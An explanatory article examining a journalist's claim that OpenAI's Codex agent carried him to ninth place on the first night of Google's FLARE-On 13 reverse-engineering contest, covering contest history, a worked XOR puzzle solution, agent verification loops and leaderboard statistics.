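# Ryan Merket's AI-assisted run in Google's FLARE-On 13 reverse-engineering contest

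## Reverse engineering and the FLARE-On contest

On 25 September 2026 Ryan Merket, who writes for the technology site RuntimeWire, reported that he had reached the top ten of FLARE-On 13 within hours of its opening. FLARE-On is a reverse-engineering contest that Google runs online every autumn. Players receive programs without any explanation and must work out what each one does. Merket credited the AI-assisted workflow he uses for newsroom investigations, and said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did the technical work.

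### Reading a program without its source

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python, with names and comments that help colleagues follow it. A compiler translates that text into machine instructions and produces a file called a binary. The binary contains very little beyond what the processor needs, so the comments and most of the names are lost.

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as recovering the program's semantics, and notes that much of the software that matters most to security, including malware, device firmware and most commercial applications, comes only in binary form.

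Analysts start with two kinds of tool, disassemblers and decompilers. A disassembler prints the machine instructions as text, one per line. A decompiler turns them back into approximate source code. For example, if one instruction compares a byte with 74 and another jumps if the two are equal, the decompiler prints something like `if (c == 'J')`, because 74 is the code for a capital J. It cannot restore the programmer's variable names, so it uses placeholders, and the reader has to infer what each variable is for. The decompilers mentioned most often in accounts of FLARE-On are IDA Pro, which is commercial, and Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released for free in 2019. Reading code without running it is called static analysis. Analysts also use dynamic analysis, in which they run the program and record which files it opens and what it writes to them.

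Malware analysts need these skills because they usually don't have the source code. When a company finds an unfamiliar program on one of its servers, it wants to know what the program took, where it sent the data and how to spot other copies, and the file may be the only evidence. In *Announcing the FLARE Team and The FLARE On Challenge*, Sikorski (2014) described how this problem arose at the security company FireEye. Its incident responders discovered malware at clients' sites, its monitoring service kept finding new threats on client networks, and its product teams wanted close analysis to improve detection. Malware authors know that analysts will read their code, so many disguise it by encrypting parts of the program, wrapping it in several layers of loaders or padding it with instructions that do nothing useful.

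Google describes a capture-the-flag contest (CTF) as a set of computer-security puzzles, including reverse engineering. Each puzzle hides a string called the flag, which players submit to the contest server for credit. In a reverse-engineering puzzle, the flag is often protected by a checker, the part of the program that tests whether an input is correct. The player doesn't know the correct input, but the program must contain enough information to test for it, and a patient player can usually use that information to work out the input.

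Every FLARE-On flag looks like an email address ending in @flare-on.com. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae's *Flare-On 11 Write-Up* quotes this convention from a 2024 puzzle. A player, or a script that tries thousands of candidates, can therefore tell a right answer from garbage before submitting anything.

### The contest

The contest is named after FireEye Labs Advanced Reverse Engineering (FLARE), the team whose formation Sikorski announced in July 2014. The first contest marked the team's launch. According to CTFd, the company whose platform has hosted later editions, FireEye also wanted a larger pool of good candidates for reverse-engineering jobs. FireEye, which then owned the incident-response firm Mandiant, renamed itself Mandiant in 2021, and Google bought the company a year later. FLARE is now a Google team, which Google Cloud's *FLARE* describes as a group of reverse engineers who specialise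 in malware analysis and whose findings feed the company's threat-intelligence product.

The contest's format has changed little. *Ready, Set, R.E* (nickharbour, 2025) describes the twelfth contest as a single-player series of nine increasingly difficult stages, solved in sequence. The handle belongs to Nick Harbour, the FLARE engineer who has announced the contest for years. Windows binaries make up the largest share of the challenges, though the 2025 set also drew on PDF, Python, Visual Basic and Web3, the programming of blockchain applications. In Mandiant's *Annual Flare-On Challenge Official Rules* (2024), "binary" covers PDFs, Android applications, images and documents as well as ordinary programs.

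Each puzzle contains the key that unlocks the next, so a player cannot skip a hard one or give all nine to separate helpers, human or otherwise, at once. On the first night, everybody is working through the same easy puzzles, which matters when reading an early leaderboard. The puzzles then get much harder. *FLARE-On 12 Challenge Solutions* (nickharbour, 2025) reports that with about a day left in the 2025 contest, 273 of 4,139 registered players had finished, and the first five puzzles had stopped most of the others.

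Mandiant's 2024 rules reserved prizes for individuals and excluded teams. Mandiant also warned that the files might contain dangerous code. Players had to run them offline in an environment they could easily restore, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one).

Players don't enter FLARE-On for the money. Every finisher in 2024 received a prize that Mandiant valued at twenty dollars, and the 2025 prize was a canvas tote bag. *Announcing the 9th Annual Flare-On Challenge* (Harbour, 2022) lists earlier prizes that included belt buckles, a replica police badge and a "cyber-styled skeleton key". The more lasting reward is a name or handle in the hall of fame on the contest's website, where FLARE also keeps past years' honor rolls, puzzles and official solutions. Players publish their own solutions, called write-ups, after the contest closes. Anyone can therefore look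 up answers to old puzzles, but a new puzzle has no published answer on its first night.

The number of puzzles and the length of the contest have varied. The first contest had seven puzzles, and the 2017 contest had twelve. For the tenth, in 2023, the team wrote thirteen and, according to Harbour (2023) in *Flare-On 10 Challenge Solutions*, set out to make its hardest contest yet. In 2024, players had six weeks to solve ten puzzles, including one built on YARA, a language for writing malware-detection rules (Harbour, 2024, *Announcing the 11th Annual Flare-On Challenge*). In 2025, the team shortened the contest to four weeks.

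Since the seventh contest, in 2020, players have been able to follow a live public scoreboard, which FireEye mentioned as new in a wrap-up republished by the vulnerability database Vulners. Merket's top-ten result is his position on that scoreboard at one moment, and it can change until the contest closes.

FLARE-On 13 opened at 8 p.m. Eastern time on 25 September 2026, and players had four weeks, until 23 October, to solve nine numbered challenges. The team had been thinking about the contest since the previous autumn. *EP18 10,000 DLLs and Too Much Math* (jstroschein, 2025) summarises a podcast in which several of the 2025 puzzle authors confirmed plans for a thirteenth contest. Players had mainly asked them for more puzzles about malware, and the puzzle authors mentioned an interest in programs written in Rust, a newer language whose compiled code is awkward to read.

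### Project Chimera, worked through

The second puzzle of 2025, Project Chimera by Ana Martinez Gomez, is small enough to follow from start to finish. It is a Python file of a few lines, most of it one long string of unreadable bytes. The code decompresses the string, loads the result as bytecode (the compact instructions that Python's interpreter executes) and runs it. That bytecode handles another long string, which contains the real program, in much the same way.

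The same trick removes each layer. SuperFashi (2025), in *Flare-On 12 Write-Up*, replaced the command that executes the hidden code with one that prints it, to get the code object without running it. The player washi1337, in *2 - project_chimera*, saved each layer to a file for a Python decompiler to read. Both had to use Python 3.12, because bytecode changes between minor versions. Washi1337 began with 3.13, blamed the resulting failure on the local setup, and lost a good part of the roughly one hour the puzzle took.

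SuperFashi, a senior engineer at a Tokyo security firm, used AI for one step. The older Python decompilers did not support version 3.12, so SuperFashi disassembled the bytecode and gave the listing to an AI model, which returned readable, commented Python. SuperFashi called the accuracy extremely good but warned that the code was "not 100% correct". It was accurate enough to show the logic, and SuperFashi did the rest in two lines of Python.

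The innermost program reads the current user's login name and combines each byte with its position plus 42, counting positions from zero, using exclusive-or (XOR). XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they agree. The program then compares the result with a stored twenty-byte signature. If the two match, it displays a message saying that it has identified the lead researcher. Otherwise, it displays a joke and quits.

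What makes this checker easy to defeat is that XOR undoes itself. If a name byte *c* combined with a number *k* gives the stored byte *s*, then *s* combined with *k* gives back *c*:

*s* = *c* XOR *k*, and therefore *c* = *s* XOR *k*

The player knows every *s* because the signature is in the file, and every *k* because the numbers run 42, 43, 44 and so on. The first stored byte is 0x6d, which is 109, or 01101101 in binary. The number 42 is 00101010. Writing a 1 in each of the four places where the bits differ, and a 0 elsewhere, gives 01000111, or 71, the code for a capital G. The next three bytes work the same way.

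| Position | Stored byte | Position + 42 | XOR of the two | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x6d (109) | 42 | 71 | G |
| 1 | 0x1b (27) | 43 | 48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0x40 (64) | 44 | 108 | l |
| 3 | 0x49 (73) | 45 | 100 | d |

All twenty bytes together spell `G0ld3n_Tr4nsmut4t10n`, and that is the name the program wants.

The program also uses the login name as the key to decrypt the flag, with a cipher called ARC4. A player who edited the file so that the comparison always succeeds would therefore still need the right name, because a wrong one would produce only nonsense. The right name decrypts the flag to `Th3_Alch3m1sts_S3cr3t_F0rmul4@flare-on.com`.

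When a puzzle relies on XOR alone, the fixed ending of the flags gives players another way to solve it. The 2024 write-up from GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae deals with a text encrypted by XOR with a single unknown byte. A player can try all 256 possible bytes and look for the one that yields readable text, or XOR "@flare-on.com" with the end of the encrypted text to get the key.

### Further up the series

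Project Chimera was the second of nine puzzles, and the later ones require more than a neat reversal. The fourth, UnholyDragon, is a Windows program with a damaged first byte. SuperFashi repaired the byte and ran the program, which wrote a copy of itself numbered 151. That copy wrote another numbered 152, and so on up to 154, each differing from the last in one byte. The calculation behind the changes was hard to follow because the program was written in Visual Basic, but SuperFashi could see that it ended in an XOR with a value that stayed the same from run to run. SuperFashi guessed that repeating all the changes would restore the original, and testing this was much quicker than reading the code. SuperFashi renamed the file to number 0, let it run through 150 generations and repaired the first byte again, and the flag appeared.

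The fifth puzzle, *ntfsm*, takes a sixteen-character input and processes one character at a time. After each character, the program saves its progress in a hidden attachment to its own file, a feature of the Windows file system, and restarts itself. From the starting state, J leads to state 2, U to state 3 and a lower-case i to state 1, while any other character produces a message mocking the hacker. The player must find sixteen valid steps in a row through a very large number of states, so guessing does not work. IDA Pro could not process the function because it was too big once the whole table of branches was expanded. Ghidra did not expand the table and worked better for this file. SuperFashi patched one instruction to get a clean view of a single branch, saw that the rest followed the same pattern, and concluded that only a program could extract them all.

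The last puzzle required that kind of automation. Sam Kim built it from 10,000 DLLs, the library files that Windows programs load, so that nobody could read them one by one. According to jstroschein's summary, Kim also said that the solution needed topological sorting (putting items in an order where each follows the ones it depends on) and raising a matrix to a power while keeping only remainders. So strong FLARE-On players were writing software to solve the puzzles before anyone in this story handed the work to an AI agent. An agent can write, run and correct that software itself.

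### Agents, harnesses and Codex

SuperFashi asked an AI one question about Project Chimera and got one answer. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that works in steps with tools. It reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the results. The ​harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the name covers a command-line program, a cloud service and an extension for a popular code editor, all of which use the same harness. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run on the user's computer. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output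 to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool call. Bolin says the model may make hundreds of these calls before the user has to type anything more.

The most important tool for a puzzle like Project Chimera is also the simplest: it runs a shell command and returns the output. The two players used only short Python commands on that file. An agent could print the file, run it, get the same version error that delayed washi1337, install Python 3.12 and try again, all in one turn.

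A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The prompt grows with every call, so a long puzzle can fill the window, and the disassembly of a large program can fill it quickly. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so an agent far into a hard puzzle may be working from a summary of what it found earlier.

The contest's warning about dangerous files also raises a safety concern. Codex restricts what its own shell tool can do, but Bolin notes that the restriction does not cover external tools the user connects. The command-line program also normally has to reach OpenAI's servers to query the model, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that puzzle files stay off connected machines. A careful player would run the puzzle in a separate virtual machine and pass only text to the agent.

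Agents can also use the specialist tools. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes free software that connects Codex and its competitor Claude Code to Ghidra, IDA and a similar tool, Hopper, so that an agent can inspect a binary and trace which function calls which. By October 2026 the project had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both the connectors and the agents were therefore available to any contestant that autumn, which matters when assessing the credit Merket gives his own workflow.

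## Merket's own account of the run

Most of what other outlets have written about Merket concerns RuntimeWire, the publication he built. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* describes him as a technology investor in Austin, Texas, who launched the site in May 2026. Kate Knibbs, who profiled him for WIRED that August, calls him a serial entrepreneur. Neither article mentions any work in malware analysis. He may well have the skill anyway, but how much reverse engineering he could do unaided matters because he credits the result largely to software.

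AI agents do most of the work at RuntimeWire, which covers startups, funding and AI. According to WIRED, they find stories, draft, edit and fact-check them, generate the images and promote the results. Merket usually reads a story before it is published, but when the agents judge that it carries little legal risk, an AI editor publishes it and he reads it afterwards. Gizmodo quotes a promise on the site's ethics page that "the pipeline starts and ends with people", which is hard to reconcile with the stories he reads only after publication. By the site's own figures, which Salkever repeats in *What If Agentic AI Is Better at the News Than Humans*, about half the stories begin with something Merket spotted, and over a recent month he made the final decision to publish on roughly six in ten.

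Merket puts his name on all of RuntimeWire's articles, so the byline on the FLARE-On article doesn't show how much of it he wrote or whether he chose the headline. The article was also about the publication's own founder, and in August RuntimeWire had no other writers. Merket told WIRED that he tries to follow journalistic standards, asks the people and companies in his stories for comment, and had issued three corrections so far. He also said he had withdrawn some accurate scoops about startups because the companies asked him to, as a favour from one founder to another.

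The contest result is good publicity for the way Merket works. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes the site as a bet that one person with the right automation could publish more than a whole newsroom. A top-ten place in a contest for specialists extends that idea to a new field. Merket therefore had a reason to present the run favorably, though that doesn't make his account false.

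### The screenshot and the headline

Merket's evidence for the result is a screenshot of the FLARE-On leaderboard showing his account in ninth place with all nine numbered challenges solved. He accurately calls it a snapshot and not a final ranking, since the contest had about four weeks left.

The headline is looser than the text, which does not call the result a finish. Most readers will take a top-ten finish to mean a place in the final table, which did not exist on the first night. FLARE-On players also call anyone who has solved every numbered challenge a finisher, regardless of position or date. The screenshot shows that Merket had finished in that sense, by solving all nine puzzles, but not that he placed ninth in FLARE-On 13.

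The screenshot showed a public scoreboard that other contestants were watching that night, so a false entry would have been easy to expose. Without that check, it would be weak evidence, because anyone can edit a screenshot.

### Who did what

Merket says he supplied the puzzle files, managed the contest account and submitted the answers. He says Codex inspected the files, formed explanations of how they worked, wrote programs to analyse them and tested the answers.

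On that description, the human half of the job required no knowledge of machine code. But a list of tasks like this one can easily leave out much of what a person can do between handing over a file and submitting a flag. *LLM assisted reverse engineering* (ioma8, 2026) describes work of this kind. ioma8, who has hacked hardware and software for two decades, now mostly points an agent at a binary and lets it work. When the agent gets stuck, ioma8 reads its entire conversation and reasoning, looks for the point where it took an unproductive approach, and suggests another. The suggestion has to be specific. If the agent has been tracing which parts of the code refer to which others, for example, ioma8 might tell it to start from the readable text in the binary instead. ioma8 warns that users need the skill to spot an unproductive approach themselves.

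Merket's account of the division of labour would fit either an analyst who stepped in like that five or six times or a beginner who only ever typed "keep going". Both could truthfully say that Codex did the technical work, but these would be very different achievements for the person and for the software.

Merket disclosed that an agent took part in the FLARE-On run, though readers still have to guess how much guidance it had. RuntimeWire had been less open a month earlier, in August, when it published a scoop about Project Parka, an unannounced meeting recorder it had found by reverse-engineering Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. Salkever, who admired the piece, noted that RuntimeWire labelled it as Merket's original reporting without disclosing whether he had searched the files himself or had agents do it. Salkever strongly suspected that agents had done it.

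### The working loop

Merket describes a cycle that Codex repeated on the challenges: identify the file, narrow the problem to one question, write a small program to answer it, and test the result against the original code.

Identification comes first because the type of file determines which tools will work. A mistake at this step can cause problems like the ones Washi1337 had with the wrong version of Python on Project Chimera.

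The second step does the most to make a large program manageable. Merket's examples of a single question are where a key comes from and what input a checker will accept. The analyst can answer either question by working backwards. For the key, this means finding the instruction that uses it, then the instruction that last wrote it, then whatever that instruction read, until the trail reaches a value stored in the file or something the user typed. The analyst can leave the rest of the program for later. In Project Chimera, such a trail reduces the whole puzzle to twenty bytes and one formula. A trail of a few dozen instructions also fits in the model's context window, while the disassembly of a whole program would not.

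Next, Codex writes a small program. It may run the checker's arithmetic in reverse, as the XOR solution to Project Chimera does, or copy a decryption routine into Python and run it on the stored data. For a puzzle like *ntfsm*, which has an enormous table of states, the program would extract the table and search it for a valid path. Writing the program also requires Codex to make vague explanations exact. If the key is derived from the file header, for example, Codex has to specify which header bytes to use, in what order, and how to transform them.

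The last step returns to the challenge itself, and here Merket gives three examples from the run.

In one, two independent methods of decrypting the same data produced the same output. For example, a player might rewrite the cipher in Python and, separately, let the original program decrypt the data and copy the result out of memory. Agreement is good evidence if the two methods could not easily go wrong in the same way. It is much weaker if they share a step, because two scripts that start from the same wrongly extracted key will produce the same wrong output.

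In another, Codex generated an input and the original checker accepted it. This is the stronger test because it relies on the puzzle author's code rather than on more of the agent's own work. It also covers mistakes that nobody thought to look for, since the checker would almost certainly have rejected the input if Codex had misread any part of the calculation that affected its answer.

The third example involved hardly any reverse engineering. One flag was in a README, the text file of instructions that often accompanies a program, so the game that came with it needed no analysis. An experienced player might have missed the flag by opening the game first and becoming absorbed in it, whereas an agent can read every file in a folder in a few seconds. The scoreboard counts the flag in full, although finding it is no evidence of skill at reading binaries.

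### Why cheap checks suit an agent

Testing an answer to one of these puzzles is much easier than finding it. The *ntfsm* program requires a 16-character input. If each character could be any letter or digit, there would be 62<sup>16</sup> possible inputs, about 4.8 × 10<sup>28</sup>, far too many to try. Testing one input takes a single run of the program.

This helps anybody, but it helps a language model especially, because models produce plausible mistakes quickly. Suppose that an agent's attempt at some puzzle is correct with probability *p* = 0.1. Without a check, the player holds an answer that is probably wrong and has no way of telling. With a check that never errs, the agent can throw away each failure and start again, and the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

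1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With twenty attempts this comes to 88 percent. A poor guesser whose answers can be checked perfectly therefore becomes fairly reliable, but it may need up to twenty times as much computing.

The check has to be very good, however. Let *f* be the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

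If *f* is only 5 percent, this is 0.1 / 0.145, or about 69 percent, and nearly a third of the agent's successes are false. FLARE-On players can recognize a false success much more easily because the flags all end in "@flare-on.com". The chance that thirteen random bytes would spell that ending is one in 256<sup>13</sup>, or roughly one in 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>, so a wrong key will not produce it by luck. A puzzle author could plant a decoy in the right format, but the contest server would reject it.

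Checks along the way matter too. Suppose a puzzle takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If it tests only at the end, it gets all five right in 59 percent of attempts, and when it fails, it can't tell which step was wrong. If it can test each step separately, it can fix an error before continuing. That is a practical reason for Merket's rule of one question at a time. The contest's locked sequence has a similar effect on a larger scale, because mistakes in one challenge can't carry over to another.

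This arithmetic is weakest in assuming that the attempts are independent. A model that has misunderstood a function will often misunderstand it again in the same way, and twenty attempts may then be little more useful than one. People who use agents for this work know the problem well, and ioma8 has built a remedy for it.

### The same loop, described by someone else

Ioma8 published a closely similar description of the method in November 2026, about eight weeks after Merket's article. Its first step is also to identify the file type, platform and build and choose a suitable decompiler, though ioma8 adds that current models do fairly well with bare machine instructions. The agent then maps the binary's main functions, main branches and imports.

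Ioma8 wrote a set of standing instructions, called hypothesis debugging, for an agent that is getting stuck. The agent must write one hypothesis about how something works in a table saved on disk. It must then design an experiment that will definitely prove or disprove the hypothesis, run it and record the result before forming another hypothesis. Ioma8 calls this a variation on the scientific method and considers it crucial because it stops an agent from "going in circles" and trying things at random. The table changes the arithmetic above because an agent that can see which explanations have already failed is less likely to spend its next ten attempts on the same one.

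Ioma8 also has the agent document everything it finds in text files as it works. The human can learn from these files, and the agent, or a different agent, can use them to continue the work after the harness has shortened the conversation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses the same method in a system that runs on Codex's own harness. Its agents work out the rules of unfamiliar games and keep files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts.

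The main difference is that ioma8 has to build the tests. Ioma8 works on real devices, including a typewriting gadget, Sony cameras and musical synthesizers, and their makers did not include a checker. When reading the code does not settle a question, the agent pauses the program at a chosen point in a debugger, inserts a probe that logs what the program is doing, or runs the firmware in an emulator. A FLARE-On player may need all of these methods too, but a puzzle with a right answer usually comes with some way to recognise it, which makes the contest easier for an agent.

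Ioma8 reports having completed several projects in six months that would each have taken years by hand. That too is one person's estimate of their own productivity. But Ioma8, an experienced reverse engineer working on different targets and mostly with a different model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had arrived at nearly the same routine as Merket and was sharing the instructions for free, so the method was neither peculiar to Merket nor secret.

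### What the newsroom has to do with it

Merket credits the workflow he uses for investigations at RuntimeWire. He describes the site's system most fully in the post from May, and most of that system would be no use in a hacking contest. A program checks every thirty seconds which news sources are due for a visit. It collects articles and social-media posts, including threads of up to about fifty posts, and stores them in a database. An agent acting as assignment editor takes up to twenty-five candidates at a time, discards anything older than about two days and decides which of the rest are stories. Other agents serve as reporter and copy desk.

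Some habits carry over. Each agent has one narrow job. A quick text-matching rule, which Merket calls cheap and disposable, makes the first guess at a story's category, and a later stage can overrule it. But these habits are common in well-made software, and it would be a stretch to call them a reverse-engineering method.

RuntimeWire made its name with a story about a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August at the Black Hat security conference. The talk was about how the company's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Merket wasn't there. He told Gizmodo that he noticed a photo on X with a code that led to the live captions, captured the transcript and submitted it to his system, which did the research, drafting, editing and fact-checking. RuntimeWire published about six minutes later, more than three hours before WIRED. Merket and his agents divided the work almost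 exactly as they did in the contest, with Merket finding the material and handing it over for the agents to work on.

The checking differs because no program can run a news story and report that it is correct. RuntimeWire's software verifies the form of all the data that passes through it, so that a date is a date and a missing field raises an error, but a correctly formed sentence can still be false. The Black Hat article went out with a typo under the headline, and Knibbs thought it odd that the article focused on the agents rebuilding a message board when the news was that they had created one at all. A human editor might have caught both problems, but no automatic test could have detected that the article had the wrong angle.

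Project Parka is the best precedent because the newsroom was examining software. RuntimeWire found traces of the meeting recorder inside Claude Desktop and asked how close it was to release. Developers often leave unfinished features in a program behind switches called feature flags, which are unrelated to the flags in a contest. RuntimeWire forced Parka's switches on in a signed-in copy of the application. If the feature had been complete but hidden, its interface should have appeared, and it did not. RuntimeWire then traced the surrounding code and found a lot of supporting work, but Anthropic was still holding back the implementation. This is recognisably the loop used in the contest, which was to ask one question, run one experiment and check the result against the original program. The answer still depended partly on judgment, since Anthropic might change the product or never ship it.

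So there is reasonable evidence that Merket, or his agents, had practised this kind of investigation before September. It is harder to find anything in his workflow that another Codex user would have lacked, since every user gets the same harness and can download ioma8's instructions for disciplined testing for free. Separating what the workflow added from what the model would have done anyway would require a controlled comparison, and Merket describes no run without the workflow.

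### What the account leaves out

Merket documents his work on challenges 3 to 9 and a suspected bonus. The first two challenges, normally the easiest, are missing, which would matter little if the rest of the record were complete.

The article has no timestamps for the work, so a reader cannot tell how long any challenge took, how long Codex ran without intervention, or whether one difficult puzzle used up most of the night. It also lacks a complete record of failures. Merket's examples are all successes, which cannot show how often the loop works, and a flag does not show how many attempts the agent needed to find it.

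RuntimeWire had held its Parka story to a higher standard. According to Salkever, the site listed the software builds it had examined, what it had tested and where the tests had failed. It also published cryptographic hashes of the files, which let other investigators confirm that they are looking at the same version.

Merket doesn't name a model version either. "Codex" does not identify one, because the same harness can run many models. Ioma8 occasionally uses it with two called Luna and Terra, and Frieder ran it with a version of Qwen, an open model unconnected with OpenAI. Without the version, nobody can repeat the run or compare it with test results for a particular model. Merket also doesn't name his analysis tools. InfoQ describes developers using the free connectors for Ghidra and IDA to find out how an application implements a feature, which is similar to what RuntimeWire did with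 Parka. It is unknown whether Merket used similar tools.

The article gives no cost for the run. Salkever puts the cost of running the newsroom at about $100 a day, not counting Merket's own fourteen to sixteen hours, but that figure covers a different job and predates the contest. The cost matters because paying for more attempts can raise the chance of success. Fewer people could repeat the run if solving nine challenges cost several thousand dollars than if it cost twenty.

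Part of this is understandable, because the contest was still open and write-ups normally wait until it closes. SuperFashi's 2025 write-up also opens with a screenshot from the contest site, but it then gives the solutions, with enough code for a reader to check them. Merket could not have published that much in September without spoiling the puzzles for everyone else. He could, however, have published a model name, a bill and a list of start and end times without spoiling anything.

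Once FLARE releases the 2026 puzzles and official solutions, as nickharbour did after the 2025 contest, outsiders can check some of Merket's examples without his help, including whether a README contained a flag and whether the checkers work as he describes. That material would not show who solved the puzzles. The best evidence for that would be the log of the Codex sessions, with every command the agent ran and every message Merket typed. Readers could count how many times he stepped in and see what he told the agent to do. Keeping such a log is feasible, since Frieder's system, built on the same harness, saved the exact text that passed through the model.

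## What the contest's records say about ninth place on the first night

FLARE-On's organisers publish participation figures in most years, and some players publish their finishing times. Merket produced neither, so they are independent evidence of how unusual it would be to solve nine challenges on the first night.

### How many players finish

In *Flare-On 8 Challenge Solutions*, Harbour (2021) counted about 340 finishers among 4,578 registered players. In *Flare-On 9 Challenge Solutions*, Harbour (2022) counted 494 finishers, by far the most up to then, and promised that the tenth contest would set a new standard for difficulty. The number of finishers then fell by more than half.

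| Year | Puzzles | Registered | Solved at least one | Finished | Share of registered | Share of those who solved one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 4,578 | 3,727 | about 340 | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| 2022 | 11 | 5,345 | 4,288 | 494 | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| 2023 | 13 | 4,767 | 2,718 | 219 | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| 2024 | 10 | over 5,300 | – | 275 | about 5% | – |
| 2025 | 9 | 4,139 | 2,412 | 273 | 6.6% | 11.3% |

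The 2025 count dates from about a day before the contest closed, so a few more people may have finished. For 2024, the organisers' *Flare-On 11 Challenge Solutions* reported 275 finishers among more than 5,300 players.

The share of registered players who finish makes the contest look harder than it is, because many people sign up and never solve anything. In 2023 the first puzzle was a two-digit combination lock. A player could have tried every combination by hand, yet more than 2,000 registered players never got past it. Most of them probably never seriously tried, though Harbour found it curious that the lock had stumped so many people.

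The last column leaves those people out. Among all registrants, the 2025 finishing rate was about midway between the rates for the hardest contest and the one with the most finishers. Among players who solved at least one puzzle, though, it was almost the same as in 2022. nickharbour also reports that players who got past the fifth puzzle in 2025 had a good chance of completing the rest.

Roughly one in ten players who start the contest finish it. Ninth place in a contest the size of 2025's would be in the top 4 percent of finishers and the top 0.25 percent of registered players. But these percentages are based on players who had at least four weeks, and Merket's claim is about a single night.

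### How long the fastest players take

SuperFashi, whose Project Chimera solution appears above, is the best comparison because the same player reached the top ten two years in a row. According to GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, SuperFashi came fifth in 2024 in around five days. In 2025, SuperFashi came sixth in around three days.

*Sierra Flare* (2025), another 2025 finisher's account, gives a more exact time of 4 days, 21 hours and 33 minutes, most of it spent on the seventh and ninth puzzles. The player had discovered the contest only the year before and decided to take it more seriously the second time.

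| Player | Year | Place | Puzzles | Time to finish | Average per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperFashi | 2024 | 5th | 10 | about 5 days | 12 hours |
| SuperFashi | 2025 | 6th | 9 | about 3 days | 8 hours |
| *Sierra Flare* | 2025 | not given | 9 | 4 days 21 h 33 min | 13 hours |
| Merket | 2026 | 9th, first night | 9 | at most 8 h 34 min | at most 57 minutes |

These accounts don't give the winner's time for 2025. It was presumably shorter than SuperFashi's three days, possibly much shorter. That year's ninth-place finisher, who would be the closest match for Merket, presumably took longer than SuperFashi.

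On these figures, Merket was at least eight times as fast as the player who came sixth a year earlier. That overstates the difference in working time, because three days include sleep and meals. Someone who slept eight hours a night and spent every other hour on the puzzles would have worked for 48 hours, and Merket would still have been between five and six times as fast.

### The clock in 2026

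The limit of 8 hours and 34 minutes comes from the timestamps on Merket's article. FLARE-On 13 was due to open at 7 p.m. Central time, the time zone of Austin, where he lives. RuntimeWire first published the article 2 hours and 35 minutes later, at 9:35 p.m., and last updated it at 3:34 a.m.

Readers can now see only the updated version, which contains the screenshot of all nine challenges solved. So if the timestamp is right, Merket must have finished by 3:34 a.m. The screenshot shows no time, and he may have taken it well before the last update.

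The earlier timestamp is harder to use because the first version of the article may not have reported nine solved challenges. If it did, Merket and Codex averaged about 17 minutes on each, including downloading the files and submitting the answers. Writing the article may have taken little time, since RuntimeWire's agents had produced the Black Hat story in about six minutes. But two and a half hours into the contest, a player could perhaps have been in the top ten with five or six challenges solved, and Merket could have revised the text later that night. The finishing time could therefore be anything from under 2 hours and 35 minutes to just over eight and a half hours.

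Neither timestamp shows how much work was involved. Because the puzzles unlock in sequence, a player can't give nine puzzles to nine agents at once, but nothing technical prevents a player from running several agents on the same puzzle and using whichever answer comes first. Many hours of computing could then fit into one hour. The timestamps also come from Merket's publication, so they are no more independent than the rest of his account.

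Google probably has much better data. Mandiant's 2024 rules made the sponsor's computer the official clock. If the 2026 server worked the same way, the times of Merket's nine correct submissions would show how long he spent on each challenge.

### What it takes to lose ninth place

Merket's screenshot shows a full score, which makes his ninth place on the first night much harder to overtake than most positions that early in a four-week contest. A player with five puzzles solved can expect hundreds of others to catch up.

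At least 273 players solved every numbered puzzle in the 2025 contest, so SuperFashi's sixth place would mean little unless something other than points separated them. CTFd, the platform that hosted the contest in 2024 and 2025, normally ranks players with equal points by who reached the total first. If FLARE-On 13 kept that rule, everyone who finished after Merket would rank below him.

Merket's place in the final table was already close to settled, so the headline's "top-ten finish" is less of an exaggeration than it first appears.

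Merket's ninth place could still change. He mentions a suspected bonus challenge, and if it carried points, a later finisher who solved it could pass anyone who had not. The organisers could also correct a scoring error.

Disqualifications could also change Merket's place. In 2021 Harbour announced a purge of some FLARE-On "winners" the organisers had identified as possible cheats, and told readers to wait for the final statistics and honor roll. A similar purge would move Merket up if it removed anyone above him.

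Google could also remove Merket. The 2024 rules let the sponsor disqualify anyone who broke them, at any time, and required players to promise that every answer was their own "original work". The rules did not explain what that means when every successful player submits the same string. A strict reading might exclude a flag that Codex found, but it would also apply to every other contestant who used an agent.

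### The eight players above him

Merket had a full score when he took the screenshot, so the eight players above him had also solved all nine challenges by then, unless the bonus had already affected the totals. This is true regardless of how the scoreboard breaks ties.

At least nine people finished FLARE-On 13 within 8 hours and 34 minutes of the scheduled opening. A year earlier, SuperFashi took about three days to finish sixth. All nine were much faster than that, and Merket was the slowest of them if the scoreboard ordered them by time.

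Eight other players matched or beat Merket's time, and it is very unlikely that they all used RuntimeWire's methods. This weakens the case that his newsroom workflow explains his result. Some of the eight may have had similar agents and others may be outstanding reverse engineers, but the leaderboard does not show which.

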